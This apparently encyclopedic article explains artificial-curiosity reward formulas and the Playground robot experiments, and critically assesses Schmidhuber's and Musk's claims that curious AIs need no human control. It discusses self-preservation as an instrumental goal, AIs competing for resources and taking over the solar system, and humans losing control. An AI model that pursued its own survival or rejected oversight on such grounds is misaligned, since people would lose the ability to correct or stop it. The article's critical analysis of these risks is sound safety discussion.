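# Curious, self-directed AI agents and the expectation that they need no control

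## What is an intrinsically motivated, curious agent?

An intrinsically motivated agent is a robot or computer program that learns from a reward it computes from its own experience, rather than from success at a task set by a person. Artificial curiosity is the kind of intrinsic motivation in which the agent earns reward for finding things it cannot yet predict or explain but can learn to. Researchers have built such agents since 1990, first as small neural networks in toy worlds and later as robots and programs that play video games. Some researchers wanted agents that explore well when outside feedback is rare, and others wanted a working model of how infants learn.

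Curious agents also matter for AI safety because nobody tells them what goals to pursue. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who introduced artificial curiosity, described AIs that "invent their own goals and experiments", "a bit like playing kids". He expected their successors to improve themselves and mostly turn to space, and he wrote that it was "OK" if humans played no significant role in what followed. Whether people need to control such an agent depends on what its reward leads it to do, and these rewards can be written as a few short formulas.

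### Two research lines

Schmidhuber began this work in Munich around 1990 and continued it at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, extended it to agents that combine a controller with a neural network model of their world. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argued that a single drive motivates exploring infants, mathematicians, composers, comedians and artificial systems. Engineers can program this drive into machines, but its role in people is a hypothesis. The same paper sketched psychological experiments to test whether the reward peaks when predictions improve fastest and vanishes when they stop improving.

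Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan came to study curiosity through their work on robots at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Paris. Oudeyer worked there from 1999 to 2007, according to his *Short Bio*, and since 2008 he has led the Flowers team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Kaplan moved to the technical university in Lausanne. In their field, developmental robotics, researchers build robots that acquire skills step by step, as infants do, partly to study child development. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner asked whether a robot on a baby's play mat would pass through stages of increasing difficulty without a person arranging them.

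### Learning without a task

Both lines build on reinforcement learning. An agent acts in small time steps. After each step it receives an observation and a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to choose actions that make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible:

u(t) = expected value of [ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) ], given the history up to time t

Here T is the end of the agent's life. Ordinarily the reward comes from outside. Schmidhuber's examples are a negative number when the agent bumps into a wall and a positive one when it reaches a goal chosen by a teacher. This works well if rewards are frequent, but not if the only reward lies behind a door the agent has never opened. Every action it has tried has earned zero, so it has no grounds for preferring one action to another. Oudeyer and colleagues stressed another problem with hand-made rewards: a robot that learns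 throughout its life should be able to do thousands of tasks, and somebody would have to design a reward for each.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to split the reward into an external part and an intrinsic part, which in the simplest case are added together. For a purely curious agent, the external part is always zero. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) lists the components of such an agent: a model of the world that predicts or compresses what the agent observes; a learning algorithm that improves the model; a rule that turns the improvement into a reward; and a separate reinforcement learner that selects actions to maximise this reward. The reinforcement learner would maximise the score in a game in the same way, since nothing in it is specific to curiosity.

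"Intrinsic" differs in meaning from "internal", although engineers often use the words interchangeably. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* illustrates the difference with a child's mathematics homework. A child who does it to escape punishment by his parents has an external motive. A child who does it because he hopes for a good job some day has an internal motive, but psychologists still call it extrinsic because he is doing the homework for the sake of something else. The motive is intrinsic only if he does the homework because he enjoys the mathematics.

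Oudeyer and Kaplan turned this into a criterion for machines. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information is about. A drive to find surprising situations meets this criterion, but a drive to find food or keep a battery full does not, because the designer has to know which sensor measures energy. This matters for safety because a purely intrinsic reward contains no term for people, property or the agent's own survival. These can affect what the agent does only through what it can learn from them, or as a means to further learning.

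### Three ways to compute a curiosity reward

The oldest rule uses prediction error. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, published a design that he had first described in 1990. The agent's model predicts what it will observe after an action, and the intrinsic reward grows with the size of the mistake. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a paper on rewards for training world models, gives the rule in modern notation:

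rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, θ is the model's current parameters, and e is the model's error. The reasoning is that a large error marks a gap in the agent's knowledge, and that the agent will close such gaps by visiting them. Schmidhuber later called it optimistic to assume that the model will improve wherever its error is high.

Learning progress drops that assumption. The agent earns reward for the fall in its error and not for the error itself. In the version of Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the reward tracks the change in how reliable the agent's predictions are. *Curiosity-Critic* writes the idea as the error on an event before the model has learned from it, minus the error on the same event afterwards:

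rₜ = e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ) − e(sₜ, aₜ | θₜ₊₁)

An agent cannot measure its progress until it has acted, so it has to estimate beforehand where progress is likely. In one of the 1991 systems, Schmidhuber trained an extra network to predict how much the model would change. Random input pushes the model's parameters back and forth with little lasting effect, and the extra network could learn this. He tested the approach in an artificial environment with random elements, where it could do better than earlier systems that explored by random search.

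Oudeyer's group measured progress over a longer stretch, because a single before-and-after comparison can reflect chance. Their robot keeps a list of its recent squared errors, averages them, and compares the average now with the average some steps ago:

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

The bar over the e marks an average, and τ is the time window, typically 15 steps. The smoothing parameter, typically 25, sets how many errors enter each average. Averaging 25 independent errors reduces random fluctuation by a factor of five. The reward is positive when the average error has fallen and negative when it has risen.

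Compression progress is Schmidhuber's most general formula. It rests on a link between prediction and storage. If a model gives high probability to what actually happens, a coding scheme can store those events in few bits: an event with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an event with probability 1/8 costs three. A better model therefore gives a shorter record of the same past. Schmidhuber's favourite illustration is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that shortens the description of a great many falling apples. The reward is the number of bits that the new model saves:

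r(t+1) = C[p(t), h(≤t+1)] − C[p(t+1), h(≤t+1)]

Here p(t) is the old model, p(t+1) is the new one, h(≤t+1) is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and C is the number of bits a model needs to encode that history. Schmidhuber includes the length of the model itself in C so that an agent gains nothing by just memorising its past. In a variant that also counts computing time, saving one bit is worth as much as halving the runtime.

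To measure progress, the old and new models have to encode the same history. Suppose the old model stored 1,000 observations in 600 bits yesterday, and the new model stores 1,200 observations in 650 bits today. Subtracting the new figure from the old gives −50, which looks like a decline but reflects only the longer record. If the old model would need 720 bits for today's 1,200 observations, the true progress is 70 bits. Testing every new model on a lifetime of data soon takes a lot of computation, and the systems Schmidhuber built used only recent parts of the history.

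### Noise, a mastered toy and a learnable toy

A small example shows how much these rules differ. An agent can watch one of three things: a screen of random noise, a toy it has mastered, or a toy it can still learn. Its error stays at 1.0 on the noise and at 0.05 on the mastered toy, but falls from 0.8 to 0.5 on the learnable toy during a period of watching. The example also covers compression progress if we treat the error as the number of bits the agent needs per observation, and assume that the record holds 100 observations of each thing and that the model's length stays constant.

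| What the agent watches | Error before and after | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 bits |
| Mastered toy | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 bits |
| Learnable toy | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, falling to 0.5 | 0.3 | 80 − 50 = 30 bits |

With prediction error as its reward, the agent watches the noise. Learning strengthens this preference, because the agent gets less reward from the learnable toy as its predictions improve. A hundred looks at the noise give a total reward of 100, while a hundred looks at the learnable toy give less than 80. With learning progress or compression progress as its reward, the agent chooses the learnable toy, since the noise and the mastered toy both give no reward.

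Unpredictable noise attracts an agent that earns reward for prediction error. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after the image of an agent that stops in front of a flickering television and never moves on. Towards Data Science's *Curiosity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also calls it the "white noise" problem. In the French magazine article *Et maintenant... la curiosité artificielle*, Nouyrigat (2017) imagined a similar case, in which an AI is completely absorbed by the ever-changing shapes of clouds.

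The noise need not be truly random, either. A short program can generate the digits of π, yet a learner that only counts how often digits occur will never do better than guessing. Oudeyer and colleagues described a robot that repeatedly runs fast against a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. Mechanics determines the bounce, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. They wrote that such behaviour "can sometimes even be dangerous". In proposing learning progress, they recognised that a badly chosen curiosity reward could create a physical hazard, which they treated as a fault in the formula and addressed by changing it.

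Rewarding a drop in error can fail if the agent compares its error now with its error a moment ago, whatever it was doing then. When it turns from the noise to the mastered toy, its error drops from 1.0 to 0.05. It receives a reward of 0.95, three times the reward for real learning, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues found this flaw in earlier designs, including their own. To avoid it, their 2007 system sorts the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations and measures progress only within each region.

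Prediction error is still used, however. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) used it as the only reward in video games, physics simulations and virtual mazes because it scales easily to large experiments. *Curiosity-Critic* helps explain why it often works. Its reward is the current error minus the error that would remain once the model had learned all it could. In a world without randomness, no error would remain, so the reward is simply the current error, which is Schmidhuber's oldest rule. In the example, the noise scores 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, while the learnable toy scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 if its error eventually falls to 0.05.

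The same 0.75 is also the most reward the agent can get from learning progress on that toy. It gets 0.3 as its error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, another 0.45 as the error falls to 0.05, and nothing after that. Similarly, the total reward for compression progress on a fixed body of data cannot exceed the original code length minus the shortest one the agent can find. Schmidhuber calls the end state boredom, though in the formula it is just a reward of zero. An agent that maximises either quantity has to keep moving to new material, whether it is studying toys, people or anything else.

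### Goals, open-endedness and control

Because each source of reward runs out, researchers connect curiosity with open-ended learning, which keeps producing new skills, goals or artifacts with no fixed end point. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) discusses intrinsic motivation as a mechanism for open-ended development in humans. The formulas alone do not guarantee open-ended learning in a machine, because the reward falls to zero and stays there when a small world has nothing left to learn.

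An autotelic agent invents, selects and pursues its own goals. The curiosity rewards above concern what an agent knows. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe rewards based on what it can do, in which the agent sets itself a target and measures how close it comes. Sébastien Forestier, a roboticist in Bordeaux, gave Nouyrigat the example of a robot in a room that could choose to raise its hand or move a ball it sees, among many other goals. The algorithm concentrates on the goals where the robot is progressing most. Goals that are out of reach at first become reachable later, so the goals worth pursuing change as the robot learns.

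An instrumental goal, in the sense that matters for safety, is something like survival, resources or access that an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan give a narrower example of a means to an end: a child who loves tennis, but does not much like cycling, rides a bicycle to the court. Cycling there serves one purpose, whereas staying healthy or having money would serve nearly all of the child's purposes. Survival can be instrumental for a curious agent even if its reward does not mention survival, because an agent that has stopped running learns nothing more. Schmidhuber's mathematics allows for this, since he noted that his utility function takes the agent's expected remaining lifespan into account, "and thus the possibility to extend it through appropriate actions".

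Whether an agent could act on this depends on how far ahead it plans. Oudeyer and colleagues had their 2007 robot maximise only the next reward, to make their results easier to interpret. Schmidhuber objected that such a robot will take a small reward now over many huge ones later. For example, it would never cycle to the tennis court. Calm behaviour in such a robot is therefore weak evidence about agents that have the same reward but plan over long periods.

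Control means people's ability to predict, steer, correct and stop a system. Curiosity affects some of these abilities more than others. An off switch works on a curious robot as on any other, as long as the robot has neither the means nor a learned reason to interfere with it. Steering is affected more. Designers steer an ordinary reinforcement learner by choosing its reward, but they can steer a purely curious agent only by choosing its environment, sensors and body. A mixed reward restores some of their ability to steer, since they can set the weight of each component. Prediction also becomes harder, because what interests the agent depends on what it already knows, which keeps changing.

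### Three meanings of "control is unnecessary"

The statement that curious AIs require no control can mean that control is unnecessary, impossible, or undesirable. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

To say that control is "not needed" is to say that the agents would do people no serious harm if left alone, so a convincing case of harm would count against it. "Not possible" means that people could not control such systems for long, whatever they tried. Somebody can believe this and think the outcome terrible, in which case it is an argument for not building the systems. "Not desirable" is a value judgement, for instance that constraints would spoil the learning or that minds of this kind ought to be free, and it could be right even if control were easy.

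Much of the engineering literature makes a more modest claim that is easy to confuse with these. When developmental roboticists write that a robot learns autonomously, they usually mean that nobody had to design a reward for each task or arrange the lessons in order. This claim is about training and leaves open whether anyone should watch the robot, confine it or be able to switch it off. Varun Raj Kompella, who worked on artificial curiosity at the University of Bochum, made this distinction when he told Nouyrigat in 2017 that restraining the curiosity itself would be counterproductive, but that people should set limits to the environment in which an AI acquires its skills.

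## What did Schmidhuber say curious AIs would do with humans, and does his reasoning hold?

In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interviewer asked Schmidhuber whether machines far more intelligent than people could one day "rule us". He said that they would not, and that they would be "super interested" in people instead. His answers make four claims:

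- Curious AIs will study people for as long as they do not understand life and civilisation.
- In the long run they will be much more interested in other AIs.
- They will emigrate, because space holds far more resources than Earth.
- They will have no desire to exterminate people, just as people have no desire to exterminate frogs.

If all of this is right, people could leave such AIs alone and come to no serious harm. But over decades of talking about the future of AI, Schmidhuber has sometimes sounded much less sure that people will be safe.

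### What he said between 2011 and 2026

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel, who was emailing AI researchers about risk, published Schmidhuber's written answers as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. When Kruel asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber wrote, "Low for the next few months." He thought there was a high chance in the next few decades that an AI at or below human level would rewrite itself into something massively superhuman within hours or days, because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". He counted his curious, problem-inventing machines among that work, but he did not predict that they would take an interest in people. He guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable" than other threats to humanity's existence, such as advanced nanotechnology.

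By 2016 he was telling general audiences that AI would expand into space. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a talk in which he expected trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. Despite the headline, he put the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years later. In April 2017 he told Deutsche Telekom that this expansion was "amazing and wonderful and exciting", and added, "that's why I'm not worried at all". He believed that nobody else had reason to worry either. But the grandeur of an expansion into space is not evidence about what would happen to people during it.

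Two months later, in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said it was clear that AIs would "transcend us", and that superhuman AI would follow human-level AI very quickly. In his Scientific American essay, he wrote that AIs would transform the galaxy "within a few hundred thousand years". In December, Axios (2017) quoted a Guardian interview in which he made the same prediction but allowed a couple of million years.

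In 2023, when prominent researchers were signing open letters about the dangers of AI, Schmidhuber told the podcast MLST that some signatories were "just seeking attention" and that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever". Tian (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, quotes him as saying that AI "currently" posed no new existential threat and that almost all AIs would soon be far from Earth. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that AI scientists would be curious about how they had emerged from human civilisation.

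The notes to a podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), attribute a stronger view to him, that AI scientists will be "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". The notes summarize an interview filmed earlier, so they are weaker evidence of his position than his own words. In May 2026 he gave a lecture in Rovinj, Croatia, on AI and the future of the universe. He said there that humanity "may not be the final stage in the evolution of intelligence, but its beginning", according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

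### Will curious AIs study people, and would that protect them?

The claim about studying people is the one of the four most closely connected to his research. A learner rewarded for compression progress needs material that it does not yet understand but can learn to understand. People are good material because their languages, economies and quarrels are full of regularities that a newcomer would take a long time to find. It is therefore reasonable to expect a powerful curious AI to pay attention to people at first.

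But an AI can be interested in people without caring about them. Scientists protect some of the animals that interest them and dissect others. Since a curiosity reward has no term for people's welfare, it favours whichever method teaches the AI most. An example Schmidhuber gave The Hindu works against his argument. While explaining how children acquire moral values, he said that parents punish a child who burns ants with a magnifying lens. That child may well be curious about ants, but the ants are safe because the parents forbid burning them and can enforce that rule.

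A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that a dead civilisation produces no new data. An AI that plans far ahead would lose future reward by destroying people, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. I think this reply is correct about extinction while there is still a lot to learn.

An AI's curiosity about people gives them much less protection against captivity or harmful experiments than against extinction. It may not protect most people, since a sample, an archive or a simulation could contain nearly everything the AI is still curious about.

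Schmidhuber also expected this interest to end. AIs will find people fascinating "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", after which his formula predicts boredom. People might delay that moment by continuing to produce new art, politics and science. But an AI may turn to something else before it fully understands people. If an hour studying people saves it 30 bits and an hour studying other AIs saves it 50, it will study the other AIs, however much it has left to learn about people. In Scientific American, Schmidhuber expected this to happen early, with only "some AIs" remaining fascinated with life and most preferring the opportunities in space.

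The AIs' interest in their own origins might last longer, but it would do little for living people. Historians can study ancient Rome without any living Romans, and future AI scientists could likewise reconstruct the beginnings of AI from documents, code and old machines.

### Would they prefer each other's company?

In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, another interview from 2017, Schmidhuber argued that superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs, because everyone is mostly interested in their own kind. His examples were politicians, reporters and frogs.

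The frog analogy is weak, because evolution gave frogs an interest in mates and rivals that an AI need not share. Schmidhuber's own theory better supports his prediction that AIs will come to prefer one another. A superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself is complicated and constantly changing, so another AI could keep learning from it for a very long time. People change more slowly. If curiosity does drive these systems, his prediction is plausible.

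This is not clearly reassuring, because once the AIs have turned their attention to each other, curiosity no longer gives them a reason to keep people alive. Schmidhuber's argument then depends on their indifference being harmless. He defended that idea in The Hindu with a rule about whom to fear: "When you share goals and have to fight for it." He said this is why man's worst enemy is another man. On this view, people and AIs will want such different things that they will have nothing to fight over.

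The rule doesn't distinguish between what parties ultimately want and what they need to get it. Two parties can have different final goals and still need the same land, electricity or metal. A farmer and a property developer, for example, can fight over a field that each wants for a different purpose. Schmidhuber's other statements also make it unlikely that AIs and people would stay out of each other's way. In 2011 he wrote that many AIs would have goals "at least partially conflicting with those of humans". In his Scientific American essay he described AIs with partially conflicting goals, each trying to survive amid "intense competition and collaboration". Such contests hurt bystanders, as human wars do when they destroy the forests and wetlands where animals live.

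### Will they leave for space?

The arithmetic behind the emigration claim is sound. The sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. If R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the sun, about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's share of the sunlight is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. Schmidhuber's figure of "less than a billionth" is right. Robots also need no air, and a machine that runs on sunlight has good reasons to prefer a place without clouds or nights.

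Schmidhuber wrongly treats expansion as departure. Unlike a person who emigrates, a factory that builds a copy of itself on an asteroid also stays where it was. When he told Tian that "almost all" AIs would soon be far from Earth, he left room for some to remain, and even a tiny fraction of an enormous population could be more than people can handle. He also said that self-driven AIs would "first take over the solar system", which includes Earth.

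Schmidhuber told Tian that no 3D printer can yet copy itself, because other machines have to extract and refine the raw materials, build the unprintable parts and assemble everything, and many people have to manage the work and carry out repairs. He expected "enormous commercial pressure" to automate the whole chain, since its owners would become very rich. The machine civilisation he imagines would therefore grow out of mines, power stations and factories on Earth, and for some time, perhaps a long time, it would draw on the same supplies as people. The abundance of sunlight in space does not settle what happens during that period.

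Abundance also doesn't last long for things that copy themselves. Suppose that a machine economy already uses as much sunlight as the whole Earth receives. The sun emits about two billion times that much, so the economy would need all of it after about 31 doublings (2³¹ is about 2.1 billion), which would take three decades at one doubling a year. Further growth would depend on other stars, and Schmidhuber accepts that nothing travels faster than light. The region within reach is then at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year per year, so its volume grows with the cube of the elapsed time. Repeated doubling eventually exceeds cubic growth, so AIs that kept multiplying at a steady rate would run short of resources again, even with a galaxy to expand into.

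However, the same figure of one in 2.2 billion is the basis of Schmidhuber's best defence. AIs that collected the rest of the sun's light could leave the Earth its share and forgo less than a billionth of the total. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough. But curiosity alone does not guarantee that AIs would have that preference, or that they would keep it after learning what they wanted to know about people.

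### Frogs, ants and Neanderthals

When an interviewer from The Hindu asked whether people could go extinct "like Neanderthals", Schmidhuber said no. He argued that people are much smarter than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. He made the same point to BCG about ants, which he said still weighed about as much in total as all the humans on the planet.

Schmidhuber is right that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to kill. He is also right to make fun of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. He pointed out that a brain produces about 30 watts and that keeping a person alive takes far more. These are good arguments against the idea that AIs would hate people or farm them for power.

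Schmidhuber's reasoning leaves out the main way people have driven species to extinction, which is by pursuing other goals without meaning any harm. Builders who pour concrete over an anthill bear the ants no malice, but they want a house and the ants are in the way. He conceded this in the same answer when he said that humans are responsible for the "accidental extermination of a lot of species". He then returned to the "silly conflict" of the films, as though the accidents mattered less because nobody intended them, though the lack of intent makes no difference to the species that die out.

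His choice of animals also favours his conclusion. Ants are small, breed quickly and can live in the cracks of a pavement, whereas people are large, have few children, and need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. To predict what happens to a species when a more capable one spreads, we should look at a range of species, including those that died out. The Neanderthals, whom the interviewer had asked about, are in some ways a closer comparison than frogs, because they lived in the same places as modern humans and hunted some of the same animals.

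A species can survive and still fare badly. We can't tell from the total weight of the world's ants how any particular colony is doing, and frogs have no say in whether people drain a marsh.

### Did he say that control was unnecessary?

Schmidhuber's clearest statement about control is from 2011, when Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building general AI. He replied with a passage from one of his papers, which begins, "All attempts at making sure there will be only provably friendly AIs seem doomed." The argument concerns Gödel machines, his theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help it achieve its goal, which can be anything. He reasoned that once somebody posts a practical version online, many users will give it different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones.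 He expected the laws of physics and the supply of resources to then determine which AIs multiply and dominate the others. He wrote that the survivors will define "in hindsight" which values are "good".

This is a claim that control is impossible in a fairly specific sense, that nobody can ensure every AI is friendly. A laboratory might still make one system safe, and governments might limit who can run the dangerous ones. The remark about survivors is a prediction about whose values will have advocates, not a reason to think those values will be good. If humans don't survive, their values may have no advocates.

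Schmidhuber's 2011 argument also undermines his later reassurances, which depend on AIs being curious. In 2011 he expected users to give AIs goals of every sort and competition to select among them. Harmless curious AIs would therefore share the world with AIs that have other goals. Competition would also select among the curious AIs, since those that put more effort into gathering resources would tend to leave more copies.

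Readers of *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* pointed out other problems. One agreed that such a recipe would be dangerous and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds it should not publish it. Another thought he contradicted himself by expecting both that an AI could become superhuman within hours and that many AIs would compete, because the first one to improve itself might take over before it had rivals. A third replied that the world is large and that an AI without physical means could face many practical obstacles. If the first AI did win outright, what happened to people would depend on its goal, and Schmidhuber's picture of a varied ecology of AIs would no longer apply.

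Schmidhuber assumes that ordinary AI products will be under control. He told The Hindu that after a car crash engineers can trace which artificial neuron influenced which, whereas a person can only be questioned and may lie. "Artificial systems, in that sense, are under control," he said. Such tracing helps explain an accident but does not by itself prevent one. In 2024 he described with approval how regulators test medical AI before doctors may rely on it, and compared this with airbags, which sometimes kill but save many more lives. He said that for the moment he trusted the combination of doctors and AIs, which he thought "probably better than humans alone", and guessed that in many cases the human would eventually drop out.

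His attitude changes when he talks about AIs that set their own goals. In the same 2024 talk, Schmidhuber said that AIs without this freedom would not become as smart as those that have it. If he is right, a company or country that restricts its AIs in this way will have less capable ones, and may fall behind one that does not. This makes control harder to maintain, but no less useful. An audience member later asked whether people could lose control over AI. Schmidhuber answered that he did not have "exactly a reassuring message", though he saw little reason to worry, and spent the rest of his answer explaining how a machine can be self-aware.

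Another questioner asked how to prevent malicious uses of AI. "We cannot prevent that," Schmidhuber replied, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them. He gave the example of the war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones equipped with AI. He saw no way to stop the arms race either, and said hydrogen bombs worried him much more.

He relies on the market instead of control. He argued on the podcast MLST that companies want to sell AI and people buy what they think is good for them, which creates a "tremendous bias towards good AI". He also said that the development of AI could not be stopped but could be "channeled". According to the podcast's notes, he supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but he sees limits to how far anyone can control the goals of advanced systems.

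Commercial pressure probably improves the AI that people buy, but it has less influence on an AI that nobody is selling. Schmidhuber himself separates AIs that serve as human tools from AIs that pursue their own goals. Customers can return a bad product, but they have no such power over a machine civilisation that mines its own metal and builds its own factories.

In his Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber also accepted that people will play no significant part in spreading intelligence through the cosmos. He wrote that even those who upload their minds into computers will have to change "beyond recognition" to keep up with AIs. He thinks this is fine because he sees human civilisation as one step in the universe's path towards greater complexity. The loss of human control may be acceptable to readers who share that value judgement, but Schmidhuber mainly gives other readers reason to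 think the loss is likely.

### Elon Musk's version of the argument

Fortune (2023) reported in April that Elon Musk wanted to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. According to Man of Many, he reasoned that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", and compared this with the way people try to protect chimpanzees. By July he had founded xAI, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

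Musk and Schmidhuber both start from AIs driven by curiosity, but they predict different futures. Schmidhuber expects the AIs to lose interest in people and most of them to leave. Musk's argument depends on that interest lasting, because he expects it to keep people alive. According to a second report in Fortune (2023), he said that a curious AI would be "pro-humanity", since humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". CMSWire reports that he compared humanity favourably with all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system. But Schmidhuber's AIs go to the asteroids for raw materials, which asteroids can supply whether or not they are interesting.

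Musk's comparison of people with bare rock also leaves out most of what an AI could do. An AI that could rearrange matter on a large scale could also, for example, keep a small population under observation, run simulations of people, or create new kinds of creature to study. People may well be more interesting than rock, but Musk's conclusion follows only if billions of people living as they please would also be more interesting than all of these alternatives, and remain so.

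Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this case in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI and shared some of Musk's unease about programming one group's morality into a machine. But he observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. Even if an AI found human flourishing interesting for a while, it would eventually learn a lot about it and turn to something else. He also doubted that leaving human society intact was an efficient way to study it.

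Alexander's objection is strongest against an AI whose only motive is curiosity. Musk could answer that xAI would also train its systems to value human life. That would be sensible, but then the AI's regard for human life would protect people, not its curiosity. xAI would have to find a way to instill that regard reliably, which the appeal to curiosity had seemed to make unnecessary.

Musk's analogy is about whether the weaker species survives, but chimpanzees survive in forests that people decide to keep or cut down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also used chimpanzees in an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), though he was not replying to Musk. He said that if people build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them and guarantee that they behave safely, people will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have in relation to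 humans. He wanted developers to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people, although he admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI.

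## How did Oudeyer's group and other developmental roboticists present curious robots?

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues talked mostly about babies, unlike Schmidhuber, who talked about galaxies. Their best-known curious machine was a robot dog that learned to bite and hit toys on a play mat.

### A robot dog on a play mat

For the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, a dog-shaped robot made by Sony, on a mat like those on which babies of two or three months learn their first movements. It had one toy it could bite and another that swung when hit. The AIBO could not walk, but it could turn its head, strike with a leg and crouch to bite. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the blow, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether the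 robot had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

The robot started with no information about how its movements and sensors were connected. It had to learn, for example, that after hitting a toy it could detect the toy swinging only if its head was facing the toy, because the sensor for swinging was on its head. A robot that moved at random would rarely learn this, since most random movements don't hit or bite anything.

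The program that chose the movements, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, is the one that measures learning progress separately in each region of similar situations. It repeated the same steps about once a second:

1. It stored what the robot had sensed, what the robot did, and what the robot sensed next.
2. It kept these records in regions, starting with a single one. When a region held about 250 records, the program cut it in two at some value of one sensor or one movement setting. It chose the cut that made the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
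3. It made a prediction for each region separately, by looking up the most similar earlier case, and added the error to that region's own list.
4. It drew up a sample of possible next movements, found the region to which each belonged, and chose the movement whose region had shown the largest recent fall in error. Typically 35% of the time it chose at random instead, which gave neglected regions a chance to prove worthwhile.

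Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation, where a two-wheeled robot made sounds and a toy reacted to them. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove. In a third range, the toy moved at random. At first the robot tried everything. It then concentrated on the easy sounds before moving on to the second range, where it could learn the effect of its wheels. It largely avoided the random range, so learning progress protected it from the noisy-TV problem. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the useful part of the task about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

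On the mat, the AIBO also began with random movements. In the run the researchers describe in most detail, it next spent a while just looking around. It then tried to bite in all directions, and later struck out without looking at any toy in particular. After that, it concentrated on looking at one of the toys, as it learned how the toy moved in and out of view. It began to regularly bite the toy it could bite only after this stage, and finally it learned to hit the other one. Nobody had programmed this order. It follows the number of settings each action involves, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for hitting.

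A run with the real robot could take nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, used them to build a simulation, and ran 200 experiments in the simulation. Every simulated robot went through a period of frequent successful bites, and 78% went through a period of frequent successful hits. The full sequence of looking, then clumsy attempts, then well-aimed bites and hits appeared in 34% of the runs. The researchers compared this mix of regularity and variety to infant development, in which some infants crawl before they can sit and others sit before they can crawl.

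This is good evidence that a curious robot can organize its own learning, but it doesn't show how such a robot treats things it can damage, because the set-up ruled out lasting damage. The researchers deliberately let each toy come to rest before the next movement, since a robot takes much longer to learn about a world where its earlier actions have lasting effects. People entered the experiment as interference, when someone walking past the mat set off the sensor meant to detect swinging toys.

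### Models of infants, and tools for teachers and scientists

The likeness to children was the point of the research, but Oudeyer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that their system "is not a model of human development". They offered it to psychologists as a way to form new hypotheses, and they doubted that a drive for learning progress could be the only motive behind a child's development.

In *La jeune garde de la science* (Cariou, Pajot and d'Erceville, 2015), Luc Steels, who supervised Oudeyer's doctorate, compared the approach with aviation, saying that physicists understood how flight was possible only once they had built aeroplanes. Oudeyer told the same magazine that he was inspired by experiments in teaching apes elements of human language, and by the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He saw the film's computer, HAL, as a pretext for asking questions about ourselves, and did not take up the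 fact that it kills most of its crew.

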